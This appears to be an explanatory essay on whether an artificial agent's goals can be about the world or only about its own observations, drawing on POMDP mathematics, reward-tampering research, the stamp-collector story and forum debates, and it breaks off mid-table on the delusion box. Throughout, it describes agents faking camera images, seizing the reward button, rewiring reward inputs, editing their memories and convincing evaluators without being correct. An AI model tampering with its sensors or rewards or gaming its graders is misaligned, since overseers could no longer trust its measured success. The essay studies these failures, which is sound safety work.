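# Whether an artificial agent's goal can be about the world or only about its observations

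## What separates a goal about the world from a goal about observations

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information through sensors and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that operates a computer. People usually describe its goal in terms of the world outside it. For example, a warehouse robot's goal might be to bring a box to a shelf. But the robot works only with camera images, motor readings and whatever it computes from them. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, therefore ask whether such a system can have a goal about the box, or whether all its goals are about its own inputs and internal readings. Philosophers ask a closely related question about how a mental state can be about a distant thing.

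Whether a goal is about the world or about observations affects what a capable agent would do. An agent whose goal is to have a box on a shelf gains nothing by faking a camera image of it there, but if the goal is only to receive that image, faking it works as well as moving the box and may be easier.

### A robot, a camera and an apricot

*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example in which someone wants a robot to put one apricot on a plate. A video camera films the room and sends the images to the robot. Whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate, she presses a button that sends the robot a signal.

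The robot's sensors are the camera and the wire from the button, and an observation is what they deliver at one moment. The robot's actions are the movements of its arm. The state is how things are in the room. It is hidden because the robot receives only images and signals that depend on it. For example, an apricot may have rolled behind a cup, out of the camera's view. The history is the full record of the robot's past actions and observations.

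The robot can use its history to learn a world-model, the part of an agent that predicts what happens and infers what the agent cannot see. The term has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes an internal model of the hidden state, how observations arise from it, and how actions change it. In such a model, "there is an apricot on the plate" is a latent variable, a quantity the robot infers from observations and never observes directly.

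Designers also give the robot something to maximise. A reward is a number the agent receives at each time step, and the agent tries to maximise its total over time. A utility is a number that scores an outcome or a whole course of events, and the agent uses it to rank plans before acting. The button signal, read as 1 or 0, is a reward, while a rule in the robot's planner that scores a predicted future as 1 if it has an apricot on the plate is a utility.

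### The two kinds of goal in a partially observable decision process

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and three functions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

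Since the agent never receives the state, it keeps a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each possible state. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor in front of it puts more weight on states likely to produce the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The agent begins with a probability of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a wall at either end keeps the agent in place. The agent steps east and does not see the goal, so its belief over the four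 cells becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second step with the same result, it is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, although that cell looks like two others. So the history can carry information about the hidden state that no single observation contains.

In this framework, a goal about the world is a function of the true hidden state, and a goal about observations is a function of the observation alone. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, write the intended reward as $R^*(s)$ and the implemented reward as $\tilde R(o)$. For the robot, $R^*(s)$ is 1 whenever the plate holds an apricot, and $\tilde R(o)$ is 1 whenever the button signal is on. A world-state goal succeeds or fails according to how things are outside the agent's sensors and memory, whatever these indicate, while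 an observation-based goal succeeds when the agent receives certain inputs, however they come about.

The notation alone does not settle whether a goal is about the world or about observations. The state of the room includes the camera and the wire, so "the button signal is on" is also a fact about the state. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives a general way to turn a reward on observations into a reward on states, which is to average it over the observations that each state tends to produce. $R^*$ is a world-state goal because it depends on the plate and assigns the same value to the same plate whatever the wire carries.

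An agent can achieve a goal about the world without ever finding out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this point about goals such as "eventually reach state $s$" when the agent has access only to observations. In the extreme case, every state produces the same observation, so the agent may pass through $s$ without receiving any sign that it has. When the goal is about observations, the input that achieves it also reveals that it has been achieved.

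The two kinds of goal also require different knowledge. Cifuentes proves that an agent that performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of state goals must carry information about the world's true transition probabilities, and that an outsider could recover them from its choices. This need not hold for goals stated over observations, because if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal while ignorant of the world behind its inputs. The theorem is modest, since in the proof the agent does best by moving at random after its first choice, and only that first choice draws on what it knows. The proof also assumes that the agent's goals are already stated in terms of true states. The dispute is over whether a learned agent could come to have such goals.

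### A utility computed on the agent's estimate

Real agents cannot evaluate $R^*(s)$, because they do not have $s$. The obvious substitute is to evaluate it on the estimate. Kaelbling and colleagues define a reward on belief states,

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a),$$

which is the average of the state reward, weighted by how probable the agent takes each state to be. A robot that gives the apricot a probability of 0.9 scores its situation at 0.9. They remark that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". Their answer is that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the probabilities are the true ones and $\rho$ is the true expected reward. That answer is sound for the problem they set themselves, in which the designer supplies a complete and correct model. The apricot robot has to learn its model,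 and nothing guarantees that it learns a correct one.

The estimate-based case seems to fall between the two kinds of goal because it can be accurately described in two ways. The utility is about the plate, because it is an average over ways the room might be, each scored by whether there is an apricot in it. It is also a function of the history, since the agent derives its beliefs only from past actions and observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward on the history can capture any task that a reward on beliefs can.

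In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed this kind of utility for agents that learn their models, to keep them from deliberately deceiving themselves by altering their own observations. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains the idea using his concern for his dogs. He judges their well-being by a mental model rather than by what he happens to see, so he has reason to avoid any delusion that would spoil the model. In his formula, the utility of a history $h$ is a sum over possible internal histories $z$ of the modelled environment, each weighted by its probability given $h$. Hibbard acknowledges that this utility must still be a function of the entire history $h$.

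Some utilities computed on beliefs are clearly not about the world. Wei examines active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience in which the agent's score includes a bonus for gaining information. The agent earns this bonus by becoming more certain, whichever way the matter turns out, so the robot would gain from settling whether the plate holds an apricot even if it found none. No weighted average of rewards on states yields that bonus, because such an average is linear in the probabilities and the bonus is not. Utilities computed on beliefs therefore include goals of quite different kinds, and only the weighted average has a serious claim to be a world-state goal.

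### Intended goal, training signal and acquired goal

So far, the robot's goal has meant the function it maximises. In a trained system, "goal" can mean any of three things. The intended goal is what the designer wants, here an apricot on the plate. The training signal is what the training process rewards, here the button press. The acquired goal is what the finished agent acts on. It comes out of training without anyone writing it down, so people have to infer it.

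The training signal can differ from the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them correct more often. In a simpler case from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), designers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red brick.

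An agent can also learn an unintended goal from a correct reward signal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in levels where the coin was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* discusses another agent, which learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and left the chests shut. Neither agent was pursuing the intended goal or its reward signal. Each had learned to pursue something in the environment that had accompanied reward during training.

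An agent may also acquire the goal of satisfying the grader, the process that scores its output in training or testing. A reward-seeking agent acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even where this departs from the intended task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that when no grader is present, the approval the agent was tracking is undefined, and the developers' intentions no longer constrain its behaviour.

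Much of the formal literature does not address which goal an agent acquires through training. Everitt and colleagues, for example, define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, which makes the signal the agent's goal by definition. Their results hold for such agents, but whether training on a button signal produces one is a separate question. The answer does not follow from the fact that the signal arrived through a sensor, or from the designer's intentions. In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a teacher shows an AI strawberries through a webcam. The teacher means "the thing that caused these pixels", but the same examples also fit "these pixels".

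### How the reading and the apricot come apart

All the candidate goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the only way to get the button pressed is to put an apricot on the plate. Arbital lists four ways in which a more capable robot could break the connection between the apricot and the reward: it could make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change the relation between the button and the signal, or take control of the reward input. A fifth way is to hold a picture in front of the camera. The table shows how far each deception reaches, assuming the observer looks at the plate with her own eyes.

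| What the robot does | Apricot on the plate | Observer sees one | Button goes down | Reward signal reads 1 | Camera image shows one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a real apricot on the plate | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Puts a convincing fake on the plate | no | so she thinks | yes | yes | yes |
| Presses the button itself | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rewires the button or overwrites the reward input | no | no | no | yes | no |
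| Holds a picture in front of the camera | no | no | no | no | yes |

The picture fully achieves the goal of a robot that aims for a certain camera image, but it does not help a robot that aims for the button signal.

Tampering means acting on a sensor, signal or record so that the reading improves but the thing measured does not. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the information that goes into it. They count putting a picture in front of a camera as the second kind, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, because the picture changes the relation between the image and the features that matter to the task beyond the range the designer meant to allow. Turning the camera to one side also changes the image, but within that range. By the same reasoning, the fake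 apricot counts as tampering, even though the robot never touches the observer or the button.

Wireheading is tampering that an agent chooses because its goal is the reading itself. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through implanted electrodes. Many authors use the word more broadly. Africa and Ting apply it whenever an agent manipulates the measurement process instead of doing the task. They treat it as one kind of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a badly specified reward.

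They also prove that an agent that maximises $\tilde R(o)$ will tamper from the first step, however patient it is, under two assumptions. Suppose one tampering action, available in every state, always produces the top reading of 1, while honest work produces at most $r < 1$ on average. Suppose also that each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Tampering at every step is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, while one step of honest work followed by the best possible continuation is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Tampering is therefore worth at least $1-r$ more, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

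This argument depends heavily on the premise that the agent can always tamper and loses nothing by doing so. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has something to lose by corrupting its observations if it uses them for both reward and navigation. The apricot robot avoids this loss because it can take over the button and still see clearly through the camera.

The usual picture of a POMDP puts the agent outside the environment, with its beliefs and reward function out of reach of its own actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to a man playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and never has to think about himself as part of it. A real robot is an embedded agent. Such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts like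 those around them. The apricot robot's memory, its world-model and the stored rule that scores apricots are all physical things in the room, so the robot or someone else could alter them.

### Four claims about collapse

People who argue that goals about the world reduce to goals about observations make four different claims, and an argument for one does not necessarily support another.

- Identity in principle: everything an agent has to go on comes through its inputs, so any goal it can act on already is a goal about those inputs, in whatever terms its designers describe it.
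- Exploitation of model errors: even if the two kinds of goal differ, an agent that searches hard for plans its world-model scores highly will find plans about which the model is wrong, and so will end up with good estimates in place of good states.
- Failure of training to select: as long as the apricot and the signal occur together in training, the training process has no ground for producing an agent that pursues the apricot over one that pursues the signal.
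- Failure of reference: nothing fixes what in the world a latent variable in the agent's model stands for, so a goal stated over that variable is not about any definite thing outside the agent.

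## The argument that an agent can only pursue its own inputs

The claim that goals about the world and goals about observations are identical in principle rests on an argument with four steps:

1. An agent's choices depend only on its internal states, such as the contents of its memory.
2. Those internal states depend on the world only through the history, the record of the agent's past actions and observations.
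3. Whatever goal guides the agent's choices is therefore a function of the history.
4. A goal that is a function of the history is about the history.

If the argument is sound, the apricot robot's goal was always to have a certain kind of record, such as one in which the camera images show an apricot, and never to put an apricot on a plate. A photograph of an apricot in front of the lens would then achieve the goal as well as the fruit would.

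The first two steps are almost truisms. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, models an agent and its surroundings with four kinds of thing (actions, observations, environmental states and internal states) and four maps between them, called observe, orient, decide and execute. In this model, an apricot can affect the robot's arm only by producing an observation that changes the robot's memory, from which the robot computes its next movement. If someone unplugs the camera and the button, the arm moves the same way whether the plate is full or empty. But the internal states also include the program and the starting beliefs, which the designers put there before the first observation.

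With that qualification, step 3 follows. Step 4 needs its own argument, because it moves from where an agent gets its information to what the agent is trying to bring about.

### Perception-determined utility

In *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), Peter de Blanc set out a version of the argument in order to refute it. The premise is that your state of mind "screens off" the outside world from your decisions, meaning that once we know your state of mind, also knowing the state of the world would not help us predict what you decide. The conclusion is that the domain of your utility function (the set of things to which it assigns numbers) consists of states of mind, so you can only ever choose between anticipated experiences. De Blanc calls such a utility perception-determined. He gives pleasure minus pain as an example, and the number of living humans as an example of a utility that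 is not perception-determined.

A reader defended the argument in the comments on de Blanc's post. If we treat memory as a kind of internal sensor, the reader wrote, then an agent only ever has access to sense data, and so "utility functions can only accept sense data as inputs". The reader also argued, more carefully, that an agent must reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function about the world. The utility functions about the world that an agent can calculate are therefore a subset of those determined by its perceptions.

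These two defences are separate. One relies on the idea that an agent has access to its inputs but not to the world. The other is a mathematical claim about which functions can stand in for which others, and it would hold even if the idea of access were confused.

### The stamp collector

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, attacked the idea that an agent can only pursue its own inputs in his short story *The Stamp Collector*. In the story, naive philosophers find a robot that collects trinkets. Whenever they offer it a choice, it takes the option that leads to the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice, bottle caps and sticks unless it predicts it can soon trade them for stamps, so the philosophers call it a stamp collector.

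The philosophers then learn that the robot is a computer program that builds a model of the world from a few sensors, some in its eyes and some inside its inventory. One philosopher objects that the robot cannot be collecting stamps after all, because the stamps are outside its head and it has no access to them. Another agrees and concludes that the robot must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory.

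Soares accuses people who make this argument of imagining a homunculus, a little observer inside the machine who can see the counter but not the stamps. There is no such observer. The counter is a register, a small piece of hardware that holds a number, and the program has no more "true access" to it than to the inventory. To make the register hold a high number in the future, the robot would have to predict which actions lead to that result and then take them, just as it must to get stamps.

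He also thinks the philosophers have explained nothing. Saying that the robot chooses stamps because it chooses a high counter is like saying that a wall is red because it consists of red atoms. A real explanation describes a mechanism with no choosing in it. In the mechanism he proposes, the program uses sense data to build a model that represents how many stamps are in the inventory. It then uses the model to predict how many stamps each available action would bring, and outputs the action with the highest prediction.

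Soares grants that someone could build a robot that predicts how each action would affect one place in memory and picks the action that makes the number there highest. He regards the hypothesis that the robot in his story works this way as more complicated, but testable. In the story, a visitor has found a way to raise the counter directly and offers the robot either one stamp, or no stamps and ten more on the counter. The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers decide that refusing to have the counter altered must have a "stampyness" worth more than ten stamps. The visitor then offers to raise the counter by an unimaginably large number, and then to set it to its maximum, but the robot takes the single stamp each time. The philosophers then propose a second hidden counter, which measures the "micro-stampyness" the robot receives at the instant of choosing, before anyone can interfere.

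By this point their theory fits any choice the robot could make. It also treats actions as if the robot valued them for their own sake, when the robot ranks them by the results it predicts.

The story works as a reply to the argument about access. An agent can act only on the future, and it has no more access now to future sensor readings than to future stamps. If an agent could have goals only about what it already has access to, it could not have the goal of receiving a certain input tomorrow either. The story does not show which kind of robot anyone will actually get, because Soares stipulates that this one takes the stamp. His remark about complexity does not settle that question. A program that predicts both the inventory and a register is longer than one that predicts only the inventory, but a program that learned to predict only the register, without representing stamps separately,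 could be shorter than either. The offer to raise the counter is still a usable test, and researchers have since run versions of it on real systems.

### Scoring the future, or scoring a future reading

De Blanc's own reply uses a diagram to show the mistake. A large box stands for your mind as you make a decision. Inside it are several possible futures that you extrapolate from a plan, and inside each future is a small box for the mind you would have then. A perception-determined utility depends only on what is in the small boxes. But you calculate the utility in the large box, where you can use everything in the extrapolated futures, including how many people there are and how many of them have ice cream. De Blanc writes that the argument confuses the large box with the small ones. The inputs to the calculation are all in your present mind, but they need not describe your future mind.

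JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, turned this into a comparison of two programs. Both contain the same routine, CalculateUtility, which estimates how good the universe's state is from the agent's current knowledge. One program looks for the action after which it expects the routine to return the highest number. The other applies the routine now to the results it predicts for each action.

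Suppose the robot can either try to put an apricot on the plate, which succeeds nine times in ten, or edit its own memory so that it becomes certain an apricot is there while the plate stays empty. The program that predicts the routine's future outputs expects an average of 0.9 from the attempt and 1 from the edit, so it edits its memory. The program that applies the routine now to the predicted outcomes scores the attempt at 0.9 and the edit at 0, so it tries to put the apricot on the plate. The two programs have the same sensors, history and utility routine but choose differently, so an agent's inputs don't determine what its goal is about.

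Commenters on the same post raised two objections. One was that a rational agent could never recognise the option of deceiving itself, because it would have to infer both that the option leads to a bad state and that it leads to a good one. The reply in the thread was that the agent has to infer only that the option leads to a bad state and that its future self will believe the state is good. People reason this way about others all the time, and an agent whose model includes its own future beliefs can do the same.

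The other objection concerned how AI programs store knowledge. The usual kind of knowledge base contains the statements the system believes, with no separate way to mark a statement as true. If the goal is a certain statement, anything that writes that statement into the knowledge base achieves the goal. This is correct for a program that checks its success by looking the statement up afterwards, but not for one that uses its present model to predict what will be on the plate. The objection therefore describes a real design flaw but does not show that every agent has it.

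Tomasik (2015) made a similar distinction between simple learners that optimise raw input and agents that define their goals relative to beliefs about the external world. He thinks agents of both kinds can fake their reward signals, and he calls this wireheading whatever the motive. But he suggests that a sufficiently intelligent agent may see that faking them would satisfy its goals less well, as judged by its current beliefs and values. He describes the argument as speculative and says that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

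### An argument about paperclips

The dispute over goals "in the map" and "in the territory" borrows a common comparison in which the map is an agent's model and the territory is the world. One of the sharper exchanges took place in the comments on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post about the view that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Commenters discussed a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

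The commenter Dmytry argued that such a machine would be harmless. He said it could turn the world into paperclips only if its designers gave it "goals somehow magically defined in the territory rather than in the map". He wrote that people who build practical AI systems define goals on internal representations, and that changing the representation is a valid way to achieve such a goal.

The commenter cousin_it replied with a program for a toy universe, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The program contains a complete description of the grid, including a copy of itself. It searches for a number that it can prove would lead to many paperclips if returned. When it finds one, it writes the number to an output register and halts. The register is connected to machinery through which the number affects the grid.

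Dmytry then looked for a way this program could cheat. It might find a number that launches a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, at the cells that store its goal and changes them so that the goal counts as achieved. According to cousin_it, it would not, because the goal "doesn't refer to a spot inside the computer running the AI". The program searches for a number that satisfies its current equation. A number that would change the stored equation does not satisfy the current one, so the program rejects it. Another participant, Vladimir_Nesov, added that a model can depict an event in the world and, as a separate element, the model's own picture of that event. A goal can refer to one of these and not the other.

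Dmytry's best answer was to ask whether the AI could tell apart two events in the world that produce the same state of its map. Any model lumps many situations together, and some of those that count as "full of paperclips" on the map will contain no paperclips. This is true and important, but it describes an agent that aims at paperclips and makes mistakes about them, not one that aims at the map. Another commenter, Eugine_Nier, criticized the example because its program starts with a completely accurate model and takes no input from its surroundings. Cousin_it suggested that such a program could build a second machine with sensors, but admitted that this leaves the whole problem to the first machine without explaining how the second should work. So the example shows that a goal computed entirely inside a machine can be about something outside it, but it gives little guidance about agents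 that have to learn what their surroundings are like.

Some machines do fit step 4. A thermostat turns on the heating when its sensor is colder than the setting. If you hold a candle under the sensor, the heating goes off and the room stays cold. Nothing in the thermostat represents the room as distinct from the sensor, so it responds to the candle as it would to a warm room. We describe it as keeping the room warm because the people who made it wanted a warm room. The apricot robot differs from the thermostat if its model predicts the plate and the image separately and its planner uses the prediction about the plate.

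### The same argument about human selfishness

People have long used a version of this argument to defend psychological egoism, the view that humans only ever act for their own pleasure or benefit. Soares makes the connection at the end of his story with a second one, in which the naive philosophers study some humans and decide that they are pleasure-maximisers. When one of the humans gives money to charity, the philosophers infer that giving it must have been more pleasant than spending it. When a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, they begin to speak of the "micro-pleasure" of choosing to jump.

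A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* offered a case meant to distinguish what we want from what we expect to experience. Your best friend is dying. If he swallows pill A, he will recover, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you swallow pill B, he will die, but you will believe that he is well and living on another planet, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Most people would presumably choose pill A, although pill B would give them much better experiences.

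Another commenter offered what he called a mild defence of the opposing view, arguing that someone who says he would die for others gets pleasure now from thinking of himself as that sort of person. In the same way, you would choose pill A because choosing pill B would feel terrible for a moment. The case doesn't rule that out, but the original claim was that we choose between anticipated experiences, and pill B offers the better lifetime of anticipated experience. To save the theory, its defender has to claim that a brief feeling at the moment of choice outweighs everything that comes after it. De Blanc thought it psychologically unrealistic that anyone could feel so much in a few moments, though he admitted he had no good evidence for this.

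Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop and philosopher, offered an answer in *Five Sermons* to why the thought of the friend's death should feel terrible. He distinguished a person's general desire for his own happiness, which has an internal object, from particular appetites and affections, which are "towards external things themselves, distinct from the pleasure arising from them". He argued that the pleasure depends on the appetite, since we would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone if we did not already have more appetite for one than for the other. In the same way, the news that a friend has recovered pleases you because you already wanted him to recover, so that wish cannot be a wish for the pleasure.

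Butler also addressed the idea behind steps 1 to 3, that everything which moves a person is internal to that person. He agreed that every affection is one's own, but since this is true of love of one's neighbour as well as self-love, it cannot show that any particular affection is selfish. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the same point in his essay *Psychological Egoism*. He argued that it is trivial that my motives belong to me, and that a motive is selfish because of its object. He also argued that a man who cared only about his own happiness, with no interest in nature, art, work or other people, would have nothing to be happy about.

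The parallel holds for the central mistake. "My desire is in me" and "the robot computes its goal from its history" both locate something without specifying what it is directed at. The parallel is weaker in another respect, because Butler's argument requires that pleasure come from satisfying an earlier desire. This is not true even of all human pleasures, since a sweet taste can please someone who was not wanting anything, and it need not be true of a machine at all. A designer can connect a button to a robot, call the signal a reward and write a planner that maximises it, without the signal depending on any earlier desire of the robot's. Butler never denied that people also have a desire with an internal object. His reply and Feinberg's show that goals about external things are possible, but whether a particular artificial agent has one depends on how it works.

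### Turning a goal about the world into a function of the history

The mathematical defence of step 3 does not depend on access or pleasure. Let $s$ be the true state of the world at the end of some task, and let $u(s)$ be a utility on states, for instance 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if there is none. Let $h$ be the agent's full history. The agent also has a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has observed anything to the different ways the world might be and might behave. Now define a new function that scores histories instead of states:

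$$v(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(s) \mid h\,]$$

This is the average utility of the states that the world might be in, given that the history is $h$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history so far. The expected utility of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(s)] = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,\mathbb{E}[\,u(s)\mid h\,] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[v(h)].$$

The first equality holds because we can average over states by first averaging within each history and then across histories. So $u$ and $v$ give every policy the same score and therefore the same rank.

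For this to work, $v$ has to be one fixed function that does not change with the policy. It is, because the agent chooses its actions from the history alone. The probability that a policy produces history $h$ and that the world ends in state $s$ has two factors. One is the probability that the policy picks the actions in $h$. The other, which we can write as $q(h,s)$, is the probability that the world responds to those actions with the observations in $h$ and ends up in $s$. When we compute the probability of $s$ given $h$, the first factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

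$$P(s \mid h) = \frac{q(h,s)}{\sum_{s'} q(h,s')}$$

The reader who said that calculable utilities about the world are a subset of those determined by perceptions was therefore right about the mathematics, as long as "perceptions" include a record of the agent's own actions. For a fixed prior, every utility function on states has an equivalent one on histories. An observer who knew only which policies the agent prefers could not tell which of the two its designers had written.

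To find the equivalent function for the apricot robot, suppose the robot can either make a real attempt, which leaves an apricot on the plate with probability 0.9, or leave the plate empty and hold a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera. After a real attempt, the camera shows an apricot with probability 0.95 if there is one on the plate and 0.05 if there is none. If the robot uses the photograph, the camera always shows an apricot.

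After a real attempt, the probability of the image is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86.$$

A robot whose goal is to receive the image therefore scores the real attempt at 0.86 and the photograph at 1, so it chooses the photograph. A robot whose goal is to have an apricot on the plate scores the real attempt at 0.9 and the photograph at 0, so it chooses the attempt.

Now we replace the second robot's goal with its equivalent on histories. If the robot made a real attempt and received the image, the probability of an apricot is $0.855/0.86$, or about 0.994. If it made a real attempt and did not receive the image, the probability is $0.045/0.14$, or about 0.321. If it used the photograph, the probability is 0.

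| History | Goal of receiving the image | History function equivalent to the apricot goal |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempt, image appears (probability 0.86) | 1 | 0.994 |
| Real attempt, image does not appear (probability 0.14) | 0 | 0.321 |
| Photograph, image appears (probability 1) | 1 | 0 |
| **Average for the real attempt** | **0.86** | **0.9** |
| **Average for the photograph** | **1** | **0** |

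Both columns are functions of the history. The function on the right assigns 0.994 to an image when it follows a real attempt and 0 to the same image when it follows the photograph. A robot that maximises this function gains nothing from the photograph, even though designers could define the function without mentioning plates or apricots. So step 3 can be true in its strongest form while step 4 is false, because a robot can compute its goal from the history without a certain image being enough to achieve that goal.

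The rows differ because the robot's history records what it did as well as the images it received. If the history contained only images, any function that scored the image higher than its absence would favour the photograph, since the photograph produces the image every time.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The equivalence assumes that the prior stays the same. Suppose the robot's gripper breaks, so attempts never succeed, and engineers correct the robot's predictions but leave the history function unchanged. The image now follows an attempt only 5% of the time, by camera error. The old function scores the attempt at $0.05 \times 0.994 + 0.95 \times 0.321$, or about 0.36, although the attempt is worthless. The robot would therefore use its broken gripper rather than ask a passer-by who would put an apricot on the plate with probability 0.3. The utility on states needs no correction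 because it still assigns 1 to an apricot on the plate. With the new predictions, it scores the attempt at 0 and the request at 0.3.

An ideal agent would never face this problem, because its prior would already include the possibility of a broken gripper and it would only have to update on the evidence. Real agents meet possibilities that their designers never considered, and engineers repair and retrain their models. When that happens, someone has to work out a new history function from the utility on states. This is a good reason to describe the agent's goal as having an apricot on the plate, and to treat the history function as a by-product of that goal and a particular set of beliefs.

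The equivalence also requires an accurate record. A robot made of the same stuff as its surroundings might use the photograph and then rewrite its memory to say that it made a real attempt. If the history function scores whatever the memory contains at the end, the empty plate now gets 0.994. If it scores what really happened, the plate correctly gets 0. But then "the history" means a series of past events that the robot's memory no longer contains, and those events are as much outside the robot's present internal states as the plate is. Someone who holds that all goals are about the history therefore has to accept either that the two goals can differ or that the history goal is about something external. A commenter on JGWeissman's post wrote that he tries to follow the standard axioms of rational choice, but that if they were restated entirely in terms of his future perceptions, he would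 deliberately break them in thought experiments that involve amnesia.

The third case is a state that never affects any observation. Suppose the plate is in a sealed room and the robot can only drop apricots down a chute. Under one prior, the chute leads to the plate with probability 0.9, and under another with probability 0.1. Both priors give the same predictions for every future observation, so no evidence could move the robot from one to the other. The formula for $v$ still gives a number, and for each prior it still ranks policies as $u$ does. But after identical histories the number is 0.9 under one prior and 0.1 under the other, and if some other use of the apricot were worth 0.5, the robot would act differently under the two priors. The value comes entirely from what the robot assumed at the start about a place it cannot observe, so it is hard to see how such a goal is about the history.

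Even when all the conditions hold, the equivalence covers only rankings and averages, and the two goals can still succeed in different circumstances. In about 6 of every 1,000 real attempts that end with the image, the plate is empty, so the goal of having an apricot on the plate has failed. The history function assigns 0.994 to each of the 1,000 attempts, including those 6.

### Sensors are also part of the world

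The translation also works in the other direction. The camera and its wire are part of the room, so if "the world" includes the agent's own hardware, an observation-based goal is a rather narrow kind of goal about the world. The definition of a world-state goal leaves out the sensors to distinguish the two kinds of goal, but this boundary has no basis in physics.

Wei's method makes this exact by averaging a reward over the observations that each state tends to produce. For the goal of receiving the image, when nothing is in front of the lens, it assigns 0.95 to a room with an apricot on the plate and 0.05 to a room with an empty plate. It assigns 1 to a room with the photograph in front of the lens. A real attempt leads to the apricot with probability 0.9 and to the empty plate with probability 0.1, so its expected utility is again 0.86, while using the photograph gives 1. The goal of receiving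 an image is now a utility on states, and it ranks the robot's options as before.

The translations preserve the ranking of policies, so we cannot tell from them whether a goal is about the history or about the state of the room. If step 4 were valid, any goal that can be rewritten as a function of the history would really be about the history. By the same reasoning, any observation-based goal that can be rewritten as a function of the state would really be about the state. Every goal in the example would then be only about the history and also only about the state, which is a contradiction.

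The two goals still depend on different things. If we take the apricot off the plate but keep the camera image the same, only the apricot goal fails, whereas covering the lens makes only the image goal fail. A robot that pursues the image therefore has to act on the world, by keeping the photograph from slipping, the lens clean and the camera connected to its power supply. To plan any of this, it needs a model of the photograph, the lens and the cable, which it knows only through its observations.

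## Agent designs that compute utility from a learned world-model

An agent can in principle have the goal of putting an apricot on a plate, rather than receiving a picture of one. A separate question is whether anyone can build such an agent if it has to learn what its surroundings are like. Most researchers who have worked on this question assume that the designers already know which variable matters, such as whether the plate holds an apricot, and ask whether an agent that computes its utility from that variable would tamper with its sensors.

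### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can control their own inputs. It introduces the delusion box, a hypothetical device between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs any observations the agent chooses. The photograph in front of the apricot robot's camera is a crude delusion box.

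Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might describe its environment and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. It discards the programs that its observations contradict and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what an agent would do with unlimited computing power. The four variants differ in their utilities and in how much weight they give to later times.

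| Agent | What gives it utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
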